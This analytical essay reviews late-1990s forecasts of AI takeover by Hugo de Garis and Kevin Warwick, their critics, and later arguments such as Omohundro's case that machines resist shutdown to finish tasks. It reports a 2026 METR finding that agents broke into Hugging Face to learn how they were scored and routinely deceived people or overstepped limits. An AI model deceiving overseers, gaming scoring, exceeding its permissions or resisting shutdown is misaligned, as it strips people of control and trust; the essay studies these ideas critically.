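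The story shows that a later form of life may have value that an earlier one could not imagine, but not that artilects would have such value. De Garis said people were too limited to know what they might create. Unlike the bacteria, people can also object to being replaced.

De Garis felt the conflict personally. His second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he dreaded being remembered as the "father of gigadeath", but he kept working. He argued that machines close to human intelligence were decades away and that, until then, artificial brains would take over dull and dangerous jobs. He wanted the public to decide before the machines became a threat, but he set no point at which he would stop.

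### What happened to the artificial brain?

De Garis's attempts to build artificial brains fell far short of his forecasts. He announced a target of a billion neurons in 1993, when he planned to use a technique whose three-dimensional version required 60,000 hand-coded rules. A much simpler design by Felix Gers, a German student, made it possible to put the neural networks directly on chips, and Michael Korkin of Genobyte built the machine.

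| Date | Size of the planned brain | State of the project |
|---|---|---|
| **1993** | 1 billion neurons by 2001 | Work began |
| **1997** | Still 1 billion by 2001 | De Garis expected the machine and the robot kitten by the end of the year |
| **December 1998** | Up to 40 million | The machine was nearly ready |
| **Early 2001** | About 75 million | The team was evolving single modules, and the kitten was about two years away |

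In *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) still called a billion neurons "reachable if we really want". The machine had capacity for only 75 million, and nearly all of its 64,000 modules had yet to be evolved. In *An artificial brain*, de Garis and Korkin (2001) allowed half an hour of human effort to plan each module and estimated that 16 people would need two years, whereas de Garis had usually worked alone at ATR.

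The modules were modest. One module could detect whether a line was moving up or down. De Garis wrote in the manuscript that some modules did not evolve as intended, or at all, and that no theory explained how to improve them. He admitted that he had no artificial brain to show journalists, who were growing impatient.

In 2000 he moved to Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the four machines for $500,000. Starlab went bankrupt in June 2001. De Garis's account of what went wrong with the machine is in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (2002), a message that the writer Damien Broderick forwarded to a mailing list. He said that poor wiring and air-conditioning made the machine look faulty, that Starlab's chief executive withheld part of the payment, and that the engineer who designed the hardware then switched it off over the internet. He said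 he had seen it running for only about a month.

This is de Garis's side of a bitter dispute. He blamed both men, had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab, and did not include their replies. Even by his account, the project was already years late when the payment dispute and the bankruptcy stopped work in 2001. He later moved to China, where in 2008 he began a project to build a brain of 15,000 modules, less than a quarter of the number he had planned for the kitten.

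### How did people respond?

Journalists found de Garis interesting and rather entertaining. *Wired* headlined its first interview with him "The Architect of Man's Demise". By late 1999 his word "artilect" had begun to spread with a more modest meaning. World Wide Words, a website about the English language, noted that people were using it for devices that learn on their own, at a time when Sony's robot dog was reviving interest in AI.

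Other technologists were more skeptical. On the Extropians mailing list, whose members were enthusiastic about radical new technology, Finney ended his 1997 summary by saying that de Garis had "a ways to go before his machines take over". In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, accused both de Garis and Bill Joy of enjoying the television cameras while offering "utterly unrealistic" remedies.

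In 1999, a member of the same list asked which side to join if artilects were extremely dangerous but impossible to stop for ever, so that responsible people had to develop them carefully. Yudkowsky replied, "Probably the Grown-Ups Team". De Garis's scheme had no camp for people who wanted to build the machines and keep them safe, because he did not believe anyone could guarantee their safety.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew de Garis slightly, wrote a friendlier profile, *Hugo de Garis*. He admired the CAM-Brain Machine but noted that users had to specify the exact output they wanted for each input, which is hard for skills such as dealing with other people. He found the war forecast much less convincing, and expected any new world war to be about religion, money and national pride. De Garis had also asked the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on "artilect ethics". Singer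 told him he could not decide between "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time".

Chris Malcolm (2000), in *Why robots won't rule the world*, dismissed all the takeover arguments as "silly" and was surprised that educated people believed them. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, later read *The Artilect War* as a religious apocalypse in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). De Garis himself called artilects gods and described Cosmism as a scientist's religion. Geraci's reading helps explain the story's appeal and its all-or-nothing choice, but the resemblance to religious prophecy doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

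### Did the political split appear?

By 2026 politicians were arguing over the question de Garis had raised, but the sides did not match his two camps. The companies that build the most advanced AI say they want to keep it safe and under human control. Whether or not they succeed, they are closer to the "Grown-Ups Team" than to the Cosmists, who would risk human extinction to create something greater.

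The closest proposal to a Terran strike came from Yudkowsky, who had mocked de Garis's camps in 2000. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an international halt to large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. He wanted states to enforce an agreement, whereas de Garis's Terrans set out to exterminate their opponents. De Garis expected his war in the second half of the century, so its absence in 2026 does not refute him.

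## Why did Warwick think robots would come to dominate people?

Warwick believed that people rule the Earth because they are its most intelligent species, so he expected more intelligent machines to displace them. The war de Garis predicted depended on enthusiasts who would accept almost any consequence to build artilects, but in Warwick's account machines could take control without anyone wanting them to. Companies and armies hand over one decision after another because each step benefits them, and by the time they regret it, they depend on the machines too heavily to switch them off.

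He made this case in *March of the Machines* and, more briefly, in the article he published the day after the book.

### From intelligence to power

In the article, Warwick reasoned that people dominate other animals through intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. He accepted that machines might never think as people do or be conscious in the same way. He expected them to surpass people anyway, because a brain has to fit inside a skull, while engineers can enlarge a machine or link thousands of machines in a network. In *Professor cyborg*, an October 1999 interview in Salon, he added that machines can sense infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays.

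Warwick thought a network that couldn't act on the physical world could take over only banking, the stock market and trade. In the book he explained that machines might get further because competition pushes companies to automate and arms races push armies to give their weapons more freedom. According to Andrew, Warwick saw a particular danger in stock-market networks, because they pursue goals and work too fast for people to check each decision. Those goals could come to include self-preservation. Warwick thought designers were especially likely to build that goal into weapons such as cruise missiles, although a cruise missile only has to survive until it reaches its target.

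He also argued that machines could acquire a "will to survive" by accident. If machines modify themselves, some may change in ways that make them resist being switched off, and those will still be running later. This kind of natural selection could happen if people stopped paying attention. But while people decide which machines to copy and which to scrap, selection favours obedience, much as it did when people bred dogs from wolves, though a machine that only appears obedient would still be a danger.

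One of Warwick's examples counts against his first step. He imagined the birth of a superhuman with 1,000 times the normal brain power, and said people could probably drop it in the Thames in concrete boots and "sleep soundly". If so, great intelligence does not give power to a being that is alone and physically weak. Machines would be dangerous because people had come to rely on them and had armed them, which is a different argument from the one about the most intelligent species.

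### The missile-defence example

Warwick asked readers to imagine a defence system that answers an attack by launching missiles or pilotless aircraft without a human decision. Its owners then make it intelligent enough to judge how best to win, and it may conclude that firing first gives an advantage. If the enemy has a similar system, that system may reach the same conclusion. Each country's safety now depends on having the cleverer machine, so each keeps improving its own. War becomes "a chess game for machines, with humans as the pawns". Neither country dares to switch its system off, because that would leave the country exposed.

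The example explains why a country might keep a weapon that frightens it. But a machine that can only return fire cannot start a war, so somebody must first let it attack. It also fires to win for its owners, so the machines do not gain power for themselves even though people lose control of the war.

A machine does not need great intelligence to pose this danger. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. A simple program connected to the launchers might have fired. Bishop, who had worked with Warwick at Reading, rejected his forecast, but in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* he worried about autonomous weapons for this reason. He cited two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until a book about flies cost more than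 $23 million.

Warwick's civilian example was the internet, which he thought people could not switch off because it was too big and they needed it too much. Dependence makes switching something off more disruptive, but people sometimes do it anyway. Egypt's government cut off nearly all of the country's internet access for several days in 2011. For Warwick's forecast to come true, people would have to keep finding the disruption too great even after the machines had begun to enslave them.

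### Human farms

Warwick based his picture of life under the machines on how people treat animals. In 1995, according to Connor, he said people could not rely on robots being "nice and generous" when people themselves were not generous to less intelligent creatures. The 1997 article predicted "human farms and maybe even human pets".

One chapter of the book is set in 2050. In it, machines castrate human labourers and trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought. The labourers live in camps, start work at 12 and work nearly 16 hours a day. By 27 or 28 most are worn out, and the machines send them to an incinerator. A few "wild humans" hide underground from poison gas. Andrew called this a "worst-case" scenario, and noted that a later chapter suggests machines might hunt people for sport. After Yudkowsky told a mailing list in 1999 that he would not fear superhuman intelligence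 if all of humanity could face it with Warwick's enthusiasm, another member, Jim Fehlinger, replied by copying out parts of the 2050 chapter.

Warwick's human labourers are useful on rough ground and in awkward spaces, but the machines must raise each one for 12 years to get about 16 years of work. Farmers stopped keeping horses for ploughing once tractors were cheaper. The comparison with farm animals suggests that advanced machines would have little use for human slaves, though it doesn't show that they would treat people well.

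According to the publisher's description of his book, Warwick proposed an urgent "anti-proliferation treaty" to prevent such outcomes. The name recalls the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, which relies partly on inspectors tracking uranium and plutonium. Computers and software would be much harder to track because companies everywhere use them for ordinary work. A treaty would also have to overcome the commercial and military pressures that Warwick described.

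### The Seven Dwarfs

Warwick's evidence that machines could develop their own behaviour came largely from the "Seven Dwarfs", a group of small robots at Reading. Nelson (1997) described them in *The rise of robo sapiens* as three-wheeled machines that learned by trial and error and could flock together or follow a leader. Andrew reported that they avoided obstacles and looked for a recharging station when they needed one. Later versions exchanged simple signals, and their behaviour improved over successive generations through a process modelled on evolution.

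In *Museum Robots*, Hutt and Warwick explained how similar robots worked in museum exhibits. The robots detected obstacles with ultrasound and located one another with infrared beacons. In one exhibit, six robots learned to follow one another in a line by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn a reward. They moved randomly at first and learned the task in about two minutes. In another exhibit, engineers programmed the robots to flock instead of having them learn. The robots followed almost the same programmed rule that they used to chase a robot steered by a visitor, but with different distance settings.

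Andrew thought physical robots could teach researchers things that simulations missed, because it is easy to make a simulated world too tidy. Reading's undergraduates found this out when they built a robot to run a half-marathon. Warwick (2000), in *The race to control the robot*, recalled that it was supposed to follow an infrared transmitter he wore as he ran. But the sun also gives off a great deal of infrared, and on that sunny day the robot headed towards it and crashed into the kerb.

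Warwick told Salon that his robots showed that machines "aren't just programmed to do what you want them to do". The robots did work out for themselves which movements to make, but people chose what they would learn and what counted as success. Warwick's forecast was about machines with aims of their own. Andrew wrote that Warwick acknowledged in his book an "enormous gulf" between the Dwarfs and machines that might challenge people.

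### The publisher's dates and Warwick's

The boldest dates came from the publisher. Besides the jacket text, it issued a description claiming that robots "could be as intelligent as humans" in ten years. A description of the 1998 paperback, the edition Andrew reviewed, omitted the ten-year date but kept the reference to the treaty.

| Source | Forecast | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| **Warwick, speech, 1995** | A computer matches some human thinking abilities | By 2045 |
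| **Publisher, jacket, 1997** | Robots have the brain power of cats | By 2002 |
| **Publisher, jacket, 1997** | Robots are more intelligent than people | 2007 to 2047 |
| **Publisher, description, 1997** | Robots could be as intelligent as people | 2007 |
| **Warwick, chapter in the book** | Machines rule | 2050 |
| **Warwick, Salon interview, 1999** | Computer brains roughly equal or exceed human ones | 2019 to 2029 |

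The forecast about cats was wrong. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that the American company iRobot began selling in 2002, found its way round a room largely by bumping into things, and it could not jump onto a shelf or stalk a bird as a cat can. The publisher's date of 2007 for human-level robots was also wrong, though Warwick's own dates were later.

### What reviewers made of the book

Newspapers enjoyed it. The *Daily Telegraph* called Warwick's book "grippingly horrible", and meant this partly as praise. Specialist reviewers were less impressed.

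John Durant complained in the *New Statesman* in April 1997 that Warwick treated machines as if they had human intentions. Warwick had written that Deep Blue "let Kasparov win" their 1996 match after showing in the first game that it was the better player. But Deep Blue searched for good moves in every game, and Kasparov beat it. Warwick's main argument did not depend on this claim, because a missile system can start a war whether or not it intends anything in the human sense. Durant also argued that computers are "expressions of our power", since people use them and not the other way round. That was true in 1997, but Warwick was asking whether it would stay true. Durant also asked why Warwick was still doing the research if he believed his forecast, and this was harder to answer.

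In *New Scientist*, Don Braben objected that Warwick never clearly defined intelligence, although his whole case rested on it. Andrew found that Warwick mostly equated it with the power to dominate. If so, the most intelligent beings dominate by definition, and a machine's skill at chess or arithmetic does not show that it is becoming more intelligent. Warwick addressed the problem in his next book on the subject, *QI*. According to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* (2000), he described intelligence there as having many dimensions and depending on who measures it. This is more realistic, but it makes the forecast harder to state, because there is no single point at which a machine overtakes people if it is ahead on some dimensions and behind on others.

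Andrew also thought Warwick was wrong to pit rogue machines against unaided human brains. People would have loyal machines on their side, which made a takeover "rather less likely". V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva made a similar point in the journal *Human Physiology* in 2000. They regarded machines as extensions of human organs, expected people to program them with human goals, and thought the occasional machine that went wrong would be no worse than a human maniac.

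The best reply to Andrew's argument is that a fault in widely used software appears in every copy, whereas other people do not share one maniac's delusions. The loyal machines might have the same flaw as the rogue ones, and people might not know which were which. The argument is strongest if people use machines of several independent designs.

He did not find the alternative to a takeover very comforting. He wrote that people can persist in a disastrous course while nominally in control, and that intelligent machines could speed them along it. He worried about machines fighting in human wars, side effects that people ignored for short-term gain, and dependence on systems with undiscovered bugs.

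### Possible but not inevitable

The most thorough reply was *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* (2000), by Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex and Kane Oliver. They thought a takeover was possible but neither inevitable nor probable. They distinguished it from machines merely overtaking people in ability, since superior machines might leave people alone.

Whitby and Oliver first defended the possibility of a robot takeover against Perri 6, a British social scientist who had called the idea incoherent. Perri 6 argued that machines would need vast knowledge of the world, good judgement and the ability to act together before they could seize power. He thought purely rational machines would struggle to cooperate, so they would have to become "machine persons" who took part in human society. Any power they then gained would resemble power that people gain legitimately. Whitby and Oliver agreed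 that the knowledge would be expensive to acquire, but thought it possible. They also thought rational machines could probably cooperate. They cited experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate. These experiments suggested that some moral behaviour is rational, and that engineers could therefore program it.

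Whitby and Oliver then disputed Warwick's inference that greater intelligence would give robots power over people. They wrote that the most intelligent or knowledgeable people do not rule human societies, and that other qualities matter at least as much in gaining power. Thomas Donaldson had made the same objection in the magazine *Cryonics*. According to John Grigg's summary, Donaldson gave the example of educated Greek slaves who served Roman masters without rebelling.

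Warwick could answer that these cases compare people with other people, whose abilities differ relatively little, while he was comparing species. Chimpanzees are strong and quite clever, yet their survival now depends largely on what people do with their forests. But people gained that power through language, tools and cooperation among millions over thousands of years, not through one person's intelligence. Whitby and Oliver were right that intelligence alone is not enough, but their examples are weak evidence about the effects of a very large gap in ability, especially if the machines can also cooperate and already run things people need.

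Their other main objection was that Warwick had not explained why robots would make the considerable effort needed to dominate people. They suspected that writers were projecting human ambitions onto machines. They accepted that someone might deliberately build a robot that wanted power, but saw this as a familiar problem of human malice. Bishop later argued similarly that a robot cannot form its own goals, and so would have no reason to subjugate anyone unless an engineer programmed it to.

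A machine could, however, seek control without valuing it for its own sake. It cannot finish a task once somebody switches it off, and extra money, computers or influence will often help it succeed. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed this argument in 2008. It gives a better reason to expect resistance than Warwick's accidental "will to survive", because the motive comes from the machine's ordinary goal.

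Recent evidence supports part of each side's case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed to want mainly to learn how their work was being scored. Two months earlier METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, had reported that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks, but that it knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios taking extreme steps to gain long-term power. Whitby and Oliver were right not to assume that capable machines would want to rule. But machines can do serious harm while pursuing a narrower goal, so their not wanting to dominate is less reassuring than Whitby and Oliver supposed.

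Whitby and Oliver proposed preventing machine domination by denying machines the motive, means and opportunity for it. Their measures included fail-safe devices, ethical programming, machines that check one another and, above all, people as the final judges of important decisions. They also warned against picturing the contest between people and machines as chess, the game at which computers had done best. Chess has fixed rules and a closed board, and one kind of intelligence decides who wins. They advised keeping the real world as unlike chess as possible, and not connecting machines to it without good reason.

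They were confident that people would make these choices. Warwick was more useful on this point because he had explained why people might not. A trading firm or air force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Keeping people in charge under that pressure would require rules that also bind competitors.

### The Christmas Lectures

The argument became a public quarrel in December 2000, when Warwick gave the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures. Michael Faraday had started these science lectures for young people in 1825, and they were now televised across Britain. Times Higher Education reported that some scientists reacted to Warwick's selection by calling him a "buffoon".

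Britain's largest group of AI researchers, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), objected formally through its committee. Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, wrote on its behalf that Warwick's opinions were far from the majority view in AI and that giving him such influence endangered "the public perception of science". He called Warwick a "computologer", along with the physicist Roger Penrose, who said computers would never be intelligent. By this he meant someone who uses computer science to tell fortunes, as astrologers use astronomy. He also made fun of Warwick's 1998 implant because a badge on Warwick's shirt would have opened the same doors.

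The committee had considered complaining to the advertising regulator about the description of Warwick as an AI expert but decided against it, according to Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000). It was considering a "robots won't rule" conference instead. Warwick dismissed the criticism, saying the lectures were "all about exciting kids and people about science". Alan Winter of the Royal Institution said the institution had received 28 complaints, some remarkably similar, and that part of the robotics world "has it in for Kevin".

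Rayner (2001), who had attended every lecture with his youngest son, defended Warwick in *A Christmas cheer*, calling the lectures "balanced and thought-provoking". Similar lectures had inspired Rayner's own interest in science more than 30 years earlier.

Rayner's letter is good evidence about the lectures, but the committee had objected mainly to the lecturer. That objection had some merit, because a child could easily have mistaken Warwick's forecast for the consensus of his field. In its article, the committee wrote much less about why the forecast was wrong. Colton explained that the society's members avoided long-term predictions and worked on proving theorems, harmonising melodies and finding protein structures. This was a respectable way to do science, but it left public discussion of the future to people like Warwick.

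### Becoming a cyborg

By then Warwick was putting less emphasis on a treaty. His main answer was now to add computing power to human brains, which he had suggested in 1995. *Cyborg 1.0* (Warwick, 2000) began, "I was born human. But this was an accident of fate". In *QI* he presented becoming cyborgs, part human and part machine, as people's only hope of avoiding slavery. He told Salon it was "a race against time".

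Warwick experimented on himself again in 2002, when surgeons connected the nerves in his forearm to a computer. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* describes how he closed his fist in New York and a robotic hand in Reading, 3,400 miles away, copied the movement. He also linked his nervous system to his wife's.

This experiment was more serious than the 1998 implant, and similar technology could help people who are paralysed. But moving a distant hand does not make anyone more intelligent, and Warwick's plan required people to keep up with machines that could grow without limit. Whitby and Oliver had pointed out, "a little mischievously", that an implant is one of the best ways to keep technology with you at all times, which they thought would make a takeover easier.

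Even if brain implants worked, they might not save humanity as a whole. Warwick told Salon that anyone who linked their brain to a computer would become "something different", with changed values and judgement. If he was right that the more intelligent dominate the less intelligent, people without implants would have as much reason to fear cyborgs as robots.
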